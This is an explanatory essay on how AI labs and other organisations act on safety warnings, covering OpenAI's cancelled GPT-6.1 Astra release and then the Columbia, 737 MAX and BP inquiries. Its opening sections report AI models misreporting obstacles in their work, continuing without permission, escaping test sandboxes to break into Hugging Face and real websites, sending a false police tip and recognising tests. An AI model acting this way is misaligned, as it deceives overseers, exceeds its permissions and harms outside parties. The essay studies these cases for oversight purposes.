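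Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company held off on releasing GPT-6.1 Astra because it was worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two respects. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, according to the Wall Street Journal's interview with Jain, which thezvi quotes. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. In a statement reported in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models, meaning that it gave up less easily when a task became difficult, but that this persistence may also make a model harder to keep within its limits.

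The teams that train GPT-6.1 Astra had to repair it. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that they planned to train the same base model further, with rewards for correct behaviour, after an investigation into the root cause. OpenAI released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation.

The repair seems to have been partial. On most alignment tests, which measure whether a model does what people intend, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, according to passages from OpenAI's test report quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. That is close to one of the two faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. These results compare GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, which was already on sale, so they don't show how much GPT-6.2 improved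 on the cancelled GPT-6.1. The new model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes its good scores a little less reassuring.

#### What had happened that summer

OpenAI made the decision after three bad months. In July it disclosed that it had withdrawn an unreleased model from internal use. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that the model had, among other things, ignored an instruction to keep its test results private and posted them online. The day after that disclosure, OpenAI announced that models under test had broken into Hugging Face.

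The company then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. On 7 August it said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had critical cyber capabilities, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported, and slowed the model's development until it had suitable safeguards. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on 3 September. At the launch, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the company had to be willing to slow down or withhold further scaling when it wasn't confident enough in safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*.

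On 20 September a research model in training got around the barrier meant to keep it off the internet and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half more hours, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Either the alert was not serious enough for August's 30-minute rule, or the teams first took it for a false alarm, or they missed the deadline by roughly two hours. IT之家 reported that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. GPT-6.1 Astra was a different model, so this pause doesn't explain its cancellation.

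OpenAI also faced growing outside pressure. Alabama had opened an investigation into the company, and on the day of the announcement Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until outsiders had approved its safeguards. OpenAI also apologised to Australia that day for responding slowly after its agents had entered government websites there, according to AFP's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026). Altman had recently joined other executives in calling for slower development, so a release over his own testers' objections would have been awkward to defend.

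#### Why this finding stopped a launch

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI kept its 2025 promise. Its deception tests had previously only tracked progress, but now a bad result helped stop a flagship release. This time the testers also had measurements, with the previous model as a baseline, and didn't have to rely on a feeling.

But the decision was also much easier than the one about GPT-4o. Users enjoyed GPT-4o's flattery, at least in the trial, whereas few customers want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did, so the evaluation team and the product team wanted nearly the same thing. Altman told CNBC that the decision was in the "normal course", since the model wouldn't have been good for users. Stopping also meant giving up fairly little, because customers already had a powerful model in GPT-6 Astra, released less than a month earlier, and a replacement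 was only weeks away. thezvi, who approved of the decision, thought OpenAI could skip an edition because its release cycle had become so fast.

All of these conditions were present at once, so the case can't show which of them mattered. A harder test would be a fault that users like, in a model the company badly needs, when nobody is watching.

### The warnings about monitoring

Before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees found a fault in the company's own tests. They warned executives about poor monitoring and were told that the models had to come out on time.

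The New York Times viewed the messages, so this case doesn't depend only on memory. In the version that DT Next carried, employees said that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many day-to-day security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved. Two employees also said that colleagues had raised concerns about testing for months and had asked about weaknesses in software the company used to manage daily safety. They said the company brushed the questions aside or acted too slowly each time.

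In July, models in a test of hacking ability escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which held answers to the test. OpenAI's later account supports the employees' central point. The company wrote in August that, before the attack, it had focused its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and on frontier training runs, and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. It now requires monitoring for all training and evaluation with tools once a model reaches a certain level of ability. The employees had apparently asked for something similar months earlier.

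It is less certain that earlier monitoring would have prevented the attack. The new system was in place during the September incident. It detected the model's escape quickly but didn't prevent it, and people then needed hours to stop the run. Monitoring in July might have shortened the attack without preventing it, which would still have helped Hugging Face considerably.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri defended the company's commitment to safety. He said it recognised "a need to move faster" on security and had slowed some AI development. The Times disclosed in its report that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

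The executives' answer is the clearest known example of a release date overriding a safety concern at an AI company, but we can't tell from two emails and a reply what else the executives knew. They may have received many warnings, most of them about things that never happened. They may also have thought the isolated environment was strong enough without extra monitoring. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* says that OpenAI later attributed the incidents to insufficient security controls and to models that advanced faster than it had expected. If that is right, the employees judged the danger better than the executives did.

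#### Findings from outsiders

Independent security researchers met similar obstacles. In July the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into OpenAI's systems. Stuckey wrote in a shared channel that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500.

In September the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit, reported a bug that could expose a user's private chats on a compromised device. The report stalled in OpenAI's official reporting programme. Patrick Wardle, an analyst at the foundation, then contacted Stuckey and some friends at the company, and the report soon reached the right engineers. OpenAI fixed the bug within about a month. Most of the difficulty was evidently in finding the engineers who could fix it. Wardle got around the delay because he had friends at OpenAI, which a less well-connected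 researcher would not have.

### The three dismissed researchers

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers the week before. By then, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had published a letter to members of OpenAI's board and to several of its oversight bodies, including the Safety Advisory Group.

Financial Express printed OpenAI's statement in full. The company's research leaders wrote that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They said the decisions were unrelated to raising safety concerns, that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so, and that it would remain extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes. They did not describe the breach, because they generally keep employment matters private.

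The researchers deny mishandling information or telling a news site, The Information, about new model designs that make a model's reasoning harder to follow. Balesni had been working on that problem, which required a lot of contact with outside experts. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed, removed sensitive details before sharing anything, and had support from executives and board members. Korbak had talked to outside evaluators during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack and believed the company's rules allowed it. Wang said OpenAI told her she had lost her job for opening an executive's email inbox. She had received access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and had opened one sensitive message by mistake, which she reported at once.

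Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because the evidence is in OpenAI's files, but the effect on other employees depends less on the answer. The researchers wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to work in ways that had been normal a week earlier, and that staff no longer knew what they could discuss with outside experts. OpenAI says its rules were clear. If so, it could reduce that fear by giving examples of permitted contact. The researchers say the rules were still changing during the Hugging Face investigation, in which case a cautious evaluator would now avoid outside contact altogether. State whistleblower laws may not help much, since they mostly protect reports to the authorities and to certain colleagues.

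The underlying finding, that newer models may be harder to monitor, remained unresolved. OpenAI agreed with the letter that the whole industry needed to commit to keeping models monitorable and said it was completing contracts with outside assessors.

David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency until he left in 2026, argued that the company deals with safety problems only after they emerge, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*.

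### Anthropic and Meta

Other companies have had similar incidents. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during testing, according to CBS News. The DT Next report mentions comparable disclosures by Google and Meta.

On 9 October Anthropic published a wider review, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually working around a restriction when it should have stopped. In one case in July, as Fortune reported, a small version of Claude sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked it as spam. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the action, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

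Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The test environment was partly at fault, so the people who ran the tests could presumably remove the danger without asking a product team to delay anything. The slow part was noticing the problem. Taking a model offline can also limit what evaluators learn, because some of its behaviour may appear only on the real internet.

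*Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (NPR, May 2025) describes internal documents in which Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Until then, human reviewers had to approve updates to products such as Instagram and WhatsApp before launch. Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire about its project and usually get an instant decision from an AI system, with a list of requirements. The team itself would then confirm that it had met them. People would still review some projects, for example when the risks were new or the team asked for help.

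Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep human experts for new and complex ones. That is a reasonable aim, because reviewers who approve hundreds of trivial changes have less time for the few that matter. But somebody has to recognise the complex cases, and under this plan much of the information comes from the product team's own answers. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company doesn't mainly judge them on privacy. The plan removes several hand-offs, and so most of the waiting, by letting the product team do part of the evaluator's job. NPR described the plan and staff members' worries about it, so its report can't show whether more harmful products got through.

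### Cases that never become public

Companies disclose some incidents only when they have to. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials knew about the takeover but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI later said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders made them public.

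In September OpenAI began to publish such cases regularly. The first six reports included one from October 2025, nearly a year earlier. The company cautioned that the reports don't indicate how often its models misbehave. Any employee can now flag a suspected incident. Asianet Newsable reported that OpenAI aims to disclose straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. These deadlines apply only to public disclosure. The reports cover what models did, so an evaluator whose warning a manager overruled would have nothing to submit if no incident followed.

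Suppose a company handles 200 serious findings in a year, fixes 180 and overrules 20. Two of the overruled findings later lead to public harm, and one of the fixes is a cancelled launch that makes the news. A newspaper reader knows of three cases, and the company overruled its evaluators in two of them, although it did so in only one in ten overall. The reader would also conclude that the evaluators are right whenever managers overrule them, because the other 18 overruled findings, some of which may have been mistaken, were not reported. If another company overruled 100 findings and by luck none led to public harm, the reader might hear of no cases there.

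Before releasing GPT-6.2, OpenAI noticed that the new models had become easier to trick into answering dangerous requests. It adjusted what they would refuse, which at least partly repaired the weakness before launch. The summary of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this in one sentence, with no mention of who found the problem or whether anyone objected to fixing it.

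## Accident inquiries in spaceflight, aviation and oil

After a fatal accident, investigators can usually obtain the emails, meeting recordings and telephone logs that an AI company would keep private. They can trace a warning from the engineer who raised it to the manager who set it aside, and interview both. The inquiries into the space shuttle Columbia, the Boeing 737 MAX and two disasters at BP all examined organisations with some kind of assurance function, which had staff, procedures and a formal right to object. In each case, the assurance staff failed to change the decisions that mattered.

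### Columbia and the missing photographs

The space shuttle Columbia launched on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam came off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing at around 500 miles an hour. Engineers noticed the strike on film the next day. On 1 February, as Columbia returned to Earth, hot gas entered the damaged wing and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) spent seven months working out what NASA had done between the foam strike and the breakup.

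The film didn't show exactly where the foam had hit, so the engineers wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. Under NASA's procedure, engineers would take a request to the Mission Evaluation Room, which gave mission control technical support. The request would then go to the Mission Management Team, the managers in charge of the flight, and finally to a flight controller who dealt with the Defense Department.

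Engineers and their managers made three requests, and none followed this route. Bob Page, who led the group that examined launch films, made the first to Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager, on the second day of the flight. On the sixth day Bob White, a manager at a contractor, telephoned Lambert Austin, a NASA manager, with a request because his engineers were worried. The same day Rodney Rocha, co-chair of the team analysing the strike, emailed his own engineering managers to ask whether they could "petition (beg)" for outside help.

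Hale and Austin both called defence officials, and by the morning of 22 January the military had begun to plan. Austin then told Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team. She asked several colleagues whether they had a "requirement" for images, and each said no, but she never asked the team analysing the strike. NASA withdrew the request within 90 minutes of making it. According to notes the board obtained, Ham said nobody could do anything about damage even if the pictures showed some. She was also concerned that turning the shuttle for the cameras would interrupt its experiments.

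Rocha's team heard that the answer was no and assumed it was a reply to their own request. They also learned that managers would reconsider only for a "mandatory" need. When the board later asked what that meant, most of the engineers shrugged. To get pictures, they had to show how bad the damage was, which they couldn't do without the pictures. Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible", printed it and showed it to a colleague. He didn't send it because he did not want to bypass the chain of command.

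Safety officials knew about the requests too. Mike Card, of the headquarters safety office, raised them with Bryan O'Connor, NASA's most senior safety official, who deferred to the shuttle's managers. A week later, Card and another senior official discussed the military's offer to take pictures. NASA accepted the offer on condition that the work did not interfere with anything else, but nobody took any pictures.

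#### How "we can't tell" became "no problem"

Without photographs, the engineers estimated the damage with a mathematical model called Crater. NASA had validated it for fragments of up to 3 cubic inches, but the foam was about 400 times larger. The model predicted damage deeper than the wing's protective tiles. The engineers discounted this result because Crater usually overestimated damage and did not account for the tiles' tougher lower layer. They concluded that the analysis did not show a danger to the flight, but stressed that the analysis was very uncertain.

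So many engineers came to the 40-minute briefing on 24 January that some stood in the hallway. An hour after the briefing began, the Mission Management Team heard a spoken summary of about three minutes. The official minutes of the team's meeting did not mention the foam.

Ham could therefore say, with some justification, that the engineers had cleared the shuttle. Even Rocha wrote two days later that the last case they had studied posed no danger. But the engineers had reached their conclusion without the evidence they had asked for, and most of their uncertainty was lost as the conclusion was passed up to management. The same could happen to an AI safety finding if evaluators without access to the final model report that they found nothing alarming, and someone later summarises their report as "passed".

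Nobody checked the belief that nothing could be done, either. The board later judged that a rescue by another shuttle would have been very difficult but feasible if NASA had discovered the damage early enough. Managers sometimes save effort by asking whether a fix exists before deciding whether to investigate, but in this case the possible fixes depended on what the investigation found.

Managers also had a reason to hope that foam was harmless. NASA's rules required them to resolve serious problems before the next flight, which was due in about a month, and Ham was to help manage that flight. A delay would have threatened the launch of a space station component on 19 February 2004. Headquarters had given managers a screensaver that counted down to that date. Senior managers told the board there had been no undue pressure, but the board believed their staff, who said there had been.

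### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

During the flight, Ham looked up NASA's reasons for continuing to fly after an earlier foam strike. She wrote to her boss, "Rationale was lousy then and still is".

NASA had made a similar mistake before. In January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing seven people, because rubber O-ring seals in one of its booster rockets failed. Engineers had seen hot gas damage the seals on earlier flights. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan explained NASA's decision to keep flying by what she called the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept a departure from the design because they have survived it so often.

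The process can occur without anyone breaking a rule. The shuttle's designers had not expected damaged seals or dangerous pieces of foam. When each problem first appeared, engineers studied it, concluded that the shuttle could tolerate the damage and let it fly. The next incident seemed to confirm their analysis, and a slightly worse one extended the range of damage they considered normal. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared this growing body of experience to an elastic waistband.

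Official risk ratings fell at the same time. NASA closed the seal problem in its tracking system the month before Challenger's last launch. Until 2002, it classified each foam loss it noticed from one area of the fuel tank as an in-flight anomaly, a category for serious problems. In October 2002, foam from this area dented part of a booster, but managers recorded only an "action" to find the cause. The action was due after the next launch, and NASA then moved the deadline to after Columbia's launch.

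Surviving a fault a few times is weak evidence that it is safe. Foam had come off the same area on six known flights before Columbia's last, including two where nobody noticed at the time. If each loss had a one-in-five chance of destroying the shuttle, there would still have been a 26% chance of the shuttle surviving all six (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). Managers also relied on a record of 112 flights without dangerous foam damage. Even that record rules out only a risk above about 2.6% per flight, with 95% confidence.

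AI companies often compare a new model with the previous one, which can normalise a fault in the same way. If a company accepts any version that fails up to 10% more often than the last, the tenth new version could fail 2.6 times as often as the original, even though every version met the standard. A fixed limit prevents this drift unless the company keeps raising it.

### A safety office that the shuttle programme paid for

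The board had expected a strong safety organisation at NASA but found one that was mostly silent. The Shuttle Program bought safety services from NASA's field centres, so its budget helped determine how much checking it got, and the safety staff depended on the programme for their livelihoods. At Johnson Space Center, one official held four safety roles across the centre, the programme and headquarters. For one pre-launch review, he was supposed to provide an independent assessment of his own work.

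Accepting risk had also become routine. NASA listed 4,222 shuttle hazards in its most serious category, in which a failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew. Managers had signed waivers for 3,233 of them, and more than 36% of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

NASA had received many warnings about its safety office. After Challenger, a presidential commission recommended an independent safety office with direct authority throughout the agency. NASA created an office at headquarters but left much of its authority and funding elsewhere. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, congressional auditors pointed out the funding problem in 1990, but NASA did not change the arrangement. In 2002 a task force proposed that an independent safety group hold one of three "keys" needed for any launch. The safety office's weakness was itself a serious finding, and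 it remained unresolved for 17 years.

The board recommended an independent technical authority, a body of engineers that would set the technical standards and have sole power to waive them. Warwick quoted board member Stephen Turcotte as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins". The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

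#### What NASA did

NASA set up the authority under its chief engineer, and a group that oversaw the shuttle's return to flight judged that this met the intent of the recommendation, according to SpaceRef. But after the first flight in 2005, the agency's new leadership moved the authority into existing engineering departments. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* describes a later version with separate authorities for engineering, safety and health, whose representatives work at several levels of the agency. These authorities are less separate than the board wanted, but in NASA's *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018), the agency decided to keep their funding independent and to improve its process for dissenting opinions.

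NASA's safety officials also became more willing to object. In June 2006 the chief engineer and O'Connor, who had deferred to managers in 2003, both opposed a launch because foam from the tank might still damage the shuttle. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, heard their objections but overruled them, arguing that the crew could shelter in the space station if necessary. He publicly took responsibility for the decision, and the shuttle returned safely.

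NASA's simplest change was to arrange for images on every future mission. In Senate testimony published by SpaceRef, the agency explained that it had seen no basis for calling the original request for images urgent. Under the new arrangement, engineers no longer had to prove that they needed images, which removed the hand-offs where all three requests had failed. An AI company could similarly give its evaluators transcripts and access to the final model before every release, without waiting for them to justify a request.

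### The 737 MAX and inspectors on Boeing's payroll

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, must certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers, but relies on manufacturers to do much of the checking. Forecast International explains that a company carries out certain regulatory tasks under the FAA's supervision. Boeing has had this authority since 2009, according to Aviation News Online's *FAA panel condemns Boeing safety culture*. Some of its employees act as authorised representatives, who check on the FAA's behalf whether a design meets the rules while Boeing pays their salaries.

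Letting manufacturers' employees grant approvals on the FAA's behalf is almost universal in aircraft manufacturing, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. The people building an aircraft know it best, and the FAA would need many more engineers to do this work without them. But an employee who refuses an approval may delay the programme on which colleagues' bonuses and promotions depend.

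Two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, flight-control software called MCAS, acting on a faulty sensor reading, repeatedly pushed the nose down. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a staff report for the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a 2016 survey at Boeing. Of the representatives who answered, 39% perceived possible undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

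The investigators also documented several cases in which representatives did not give the FAA information that might have made the aircraft safer. Business Jet Traveler reports that concerns one representative raised inside Boeing in 2016 never reached the FAA and did not lead to adequate design changes. The representative had a formal link to the FAA, which could refuse certification, but raised the concerns only with the company.

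Other warnings did reach the regulator, but FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). Those experts did not work for the same employer as the engineers they checked, so they were more independent than evaluators at any AI company. They were still overruled because their own managers gave way. Moving evaluators out of a product team would likewise achieve little if the executive they report to is as worried about the launch date as the product team is.

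The committee's Democratic majority wrote the House report and wanted Congress to change the law, so the report's harsher judgements deserve some caution. The survey and the internal messages are harder to dismiss.

#### The expert panel and the reforms

In 2020, Congress ordered outside experts to examine how Boeing and other manufacturers managed safety. In February 2024, the experts reported a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and its workers (Koenig, 2024). Employees who checked the company's planes doubted that they could raise problems without retaliation. Boeing's training and procedures also changed so often that staff were confused.

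The panel reported to the FAA that a reorganisation at Boeing had reduced managers' opportunities to interfere with the representatives or retaliate against them. But some opportunities remained, particularly in decisions about salary and whom to lay off first.

The panel made 53 recommendations, 44 of them for Boeing alone. The FAA accepted them all and said in an update to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024) that it was tracking each one, but the update did not say how many were complete. In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years, so in 2026 company employees still do certification work for the government. The FAA also began to let Boeing issue final safety certificates for some new aircraft again, with Boeing and FAA inspectors alternating weeks. This is a cautious way to restore trust, because the agency can compare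 Boeing's weeks with its own.

### BP and the case for a separate reporting line

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured 180. Coppack reports that federal investigators attributed the accident to "organisational and safety deficiencies at all levels" of the company. BP accepted that it had problems but "strongly disagreed" that poor safety was institutionalised (Pitcher, 2007, *BP rejects US Chemical Safety Board's finding of institutionalised culture*).

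BP ran its sites as largely separate businesses. Each had to meet commercial targets, and headquarters mainly checked whether it had cut costs. Engineers Ireland points out that the company centralised its financial control but not its management of process safety (the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic leaks). London would soon question a refinery manager about a missed budget, but a delay in replacing dangerous equipment might go unquestioned.

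Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who has written books on BP's Texas City refinery explosion and Gulf of Mexico blowout, argues that safety specialists should not report to the managers whose work they check. A safety engineer who reports to a refinery's manager depends on someone judged mainly on financial results. If the engineer asks for an expensive shutdown, the manager can refuse without anyone more senior finding out. Hopkins proposes that the engineer report to a more senior safety specialist outside the refinery, who would report to an executive directly under the chief executive. If the refinery manager disagreed with the engineer, the dispute would go up two separate reporting lines until it reached someone responsible for both safety and profit.

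Hopkins (2014) therefore argues in *Why 'safety cultures' don't work* that oil companies will not become highly reliable through posters and training that urge front-line workers to care more about safety. He says company leaders have to identify the warning signs of a catastrophe and insist on eliminating them.

BP's second disaster makes Hopkins's argument more persuasive. According to testimony at a U.S. Senate hearing, regulators fined the company a record $87 million in October 2009 for not correcting hazards after the Texas City explosion. Six months later a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out under the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing 11 workers. The crew had tested whether cement had sealed the well. The pressure readings indicated that it had not, but the crew accepted a harmless explanation and carried on. After the disaster, BP created a powerful central safety division,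 very similar to what Hopkins had recommended, with its own staff inside the business units and authority to intervene in their work.

#### The objections

Critics can argue that a central specialist knows less about a particular refinery than the people who run it. Specialists who visit twice a year may check the paperwork and miss a valve that sticks in cold weather. A separate safety department also makes it easy for line managers to treat safety as that department's problem. After the Texas City refinery explosion, a panel reviewed BP's American refineries. In recommendations reproduced by ICW Group, it urged BP to strengthen accountability for process safety at every level of line management and to give those managers better-coordinated specialist support. This leaves the main responsibility with the people who can change the equipment.

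The Columbia accident supports part of this objection. Rocha worked in an engineering department outside the Shuttle Program and sent his request through that department's separate reporting line. Shuttle managers took it for an optional engineering wish, partly because it hadn't come through their own channels. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought his team had the right expertise but little connection to the managers running the flight. It concluded that a reliable organisation has to be able to work both centrally and locally.

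Hopkins's proposal can meet these objections if specialists work on site and line managers remain responsible for repairs. The separate reporting line would then control only the specialists' pay and their judgement about whether the evidence is good enough, much as in the three lines model. That line still needs a head senior enough to get a decision changed.

### Money, authority and proof

| | Columbia | 737 MAX | BP |
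|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid for the checking | Largely the Shuttle Program | Boeing paid the representatives; the government paid the FAA's experts | Mostly the business units |
| Reporting line | Several overlapping lines, some through the programme | Boeing managers, with duties to the FAA | Mainly local managers |
| Power to stop work | Any employee, on paper; senior managers, in practice | Representatives could refuse approval; the FAA could refuse certification | Local managers; rig workers too, on paper |
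| Burden of proof | Engineers had to show that the shuttle was unsafe | Boeing had to show that the aircraft met the rules, but held most of the evidence | Work usually went on unless somebody showed a danger |

In all three cases, people who did much of the checking depended financially on the operation they checked. Independent funding therefore seems a sensible minimum, though the FAA experts had it and still did not prevail. A formal right to stop work was fairly common but did little good by itself. NASA told the board that any employee could halt an operation at the first hint of a problem, yet members of Rocha's team said they had expected ridicule if they pressed their concerns.

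The three cases differ most in who had to prove what. NASA usually required engineers to show that a flight was safe, but it reversed this rule and made them show that it was unsafe. Aviation law requires the manufacturer to show that its aircraft is safe, as a safety case would require of an AI product team, but Boeing's employees did much of the checking and the company decided what to pass on. A safety case would have the same weakness if the product team both wrote it and chose which test results the reviewers saw.

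These inquiries are good evidence of how organisations fail. Few other sources could show that NASA withdrew a request because several managers, none of whom had made it, said they had no requirement for it. But investigators study organisations that have had a disaster, and seldom examine similarly structured ones that have not. NASA flew 87 successful shuttle missions between Challenger and Columbia with roughly the safety organisation the board condemned. Some of those flights may have been lucky, and on others the safety staff may have caught serious faults.

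The record after the reforms is no more conclusive. NASA flew 22 more shuttle missions and lost none, but at the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, it would still have had about a 68% chance of that result.

Knowing the outcome also affects how people interpret a warning. Rocha's emails stand out because Columbia was lost, but shuttle managers must have read many worried emails about flights that landed safely. Explanations based on culture are especially hard to test, and a contributor quoted in a history published by NASA (2006) calls organisational culture a "slippery concept". Funding and reporting lines are at least written down, so a company can check and change them.

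#### Where AI development differs

A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it quickly, as OpenAI did with a GPT-4o update. NASA couldn't bring Columbia back undamaged, and regulators grounded the 737 MAX only after a second crash, five months after the first. Releasing a model and watching it closely may therefore be reasonable if its fault is mild, easy to notice and reversible, whereas launching a damaged spacecraft is not. But a rollback can't undo bad medical advice that somebody has already followed or a break-in that an AI agent has already carried out, and the company can't withdraw copies that users have downloaded.

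NASA had a handful of foam strikes to study, while an AI evaluation team can run thousands of conversations in a day and measure a failure rate before anyone gets hurt. The team therefore has less excuse for treating a few uneventful releases as proof of safety. However, simulated conversations may not resemble real ones, and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

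Harm from a chatbot leaves no wreckage and may prompt no official inquiry, so a company can go on thinking a fault is harmless for longer than NASA could. New models also arrive quickly. Gomez and colleagues estimated an average of roughly 110 days between major releases, so an inquiry as long as Columbia's would finish after about two more of them. Investigators would therefore need the company to have kept the old model, its test results and the messages about it.

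## Measured rates of fixing and the effect of deadlines and rank

Accident inquiries rarely show how many warnings people acted on, but a few organisations keep count. Software companies record which bug reports lead to a fix, and government auditors record which of their recommendations agencies carry out. Two economists have also compared banks whose risk officers had different levels of standing. All of this evidence comes from outside AI safety. Nobody assigned the deadlines, reporting methods or job titles at random, so other differences could explain part of each result.

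### The same warnings, sent as a list and shown during review

Facebook's engineers use Infer, a program that examines code without running it, to find likely faults such as crashes caused by missing data. At first, the engineers who built Infer ran it every night on all of Facebook's Android code. They reviewed the results by hand and assigned 20 to 30 warnings to the developers who seemed best able to deal with them. Developers fixed almost none of the faults, although the engineers estimated that fewer than 20% of the warnings were false alarms.

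The engineers then moved Infer's warnings to code review, when Facebook programmers submit a change for colleagues to check. Infer commented on each change during the review, usually within about 20 minutes, and developers fixed more than 70% of the faults it reported. The analysis and the rate of false alarms were the same as before.

This surprised Infer's builders but not the developers. A developer who gets a warning about unrelated code has to stop the current task, work out how the other code behaves, and later return to the original work. During a review, the developer is already thinking about the code. Someone also has to find an owner for each fault on a nightly list, and the person who wrote the code may have moved to other work or left the company. A warning about a change submitted that morning reaches the right person almost automatically.

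Timing and ownership may not account for the whole difference. The list covered code already in use, where the crashes that bothered many people had presumably been noticed already, while the review comments covered new faults in code nobody had used yet, so the later warnings may have been more worth fixing. A repair also takes less work before other code depends on the faulty part, and colleagues reading the review can see when an author ignores a warning. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, even with so few warnings in the first trial, but several things changed at once.

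For security faults, Facebook uses a second program, Zoncolan, which sends its warnings to a security engineer on duty instead of directly to developers. The engineer can comment on a change in progress. Security engineers also search the existing code and create tasks for product engineers when a problem seems important enough. More than 80% of Zoncolan's reports lead to some action, but creating a task can count as an action even if the product engineer never completes it, so the share of reports that lead to a fix may be lower. Google has also built its analysis tools into developers' ordinary workflow, and it tracks how well the tools perform.

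An AI company could copy part of this by running a short set of safety tests whenever an engineer edits a system prompt or a filter, and showing that engineer the result within minutes. This would be harder with training, because a run can take weeks and the engineers may have moved on to other work before the evaluators have a model to test. Some faults also can't be traced to one engineer's change. Each change in the GPT-4o update looked beneficial by itself, so testing them one at a time would not have produced a warning.

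### Ninety days, then publication

Project Zero is a team at Google that looks for unknown security flaws in widely used software, much of it made by other companies. It can't order Apple or Microsoft to repair a flaw. It sends the developer a technical description and publishes the details after 90 days if no repair is available. If the developer releases a repair in time, Project Zero waits 30 days after the release before publishing, so that users can install it.

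Google Project Zero's explanation of this policy (2019, still updated) describes what happened without deadlines. For more than a decade, the team's researchers had let developers set the timetable. Many repairs took over six months, and some were never made. The team gives no count for that period, though it would be the natural comparison.

The counts since then are much better and allow a rough comparison between the first months of the policy and the period after February 2015, when Project Zero began offering 14 extra days to developers who promised a repair within that time. The last row of the table comes from Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, a public list of its reports, and includes only reports whose 90 days had run out by 3 November 2026.

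| Reports | Number | Fixed within 90 days | Fixed in the next 14 days | No fix in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 13 February 2015 | 204 | 169 (83%) | No extension offered | 35 (17%) |
| February 2015 to July 2025 | 1,927 | 1,629 (85%) | 238 (12%) | 60 (3%) |
| Filed in 2026 | 46 | 37 (80%) | 3 (7%) | 6 (13%) |

Google Project Zero reports that 96.9% of the issues in the middle row were fixed under deadline. But the share fixed within the original 90 days hardly changed after 2015, and nearly all of the improvement came from the two-week extension. Some developers may have used the extension because it was available. Others release fixes on a fixed day each month, and before the extension they could miss the deadline by two days for that reason alone.

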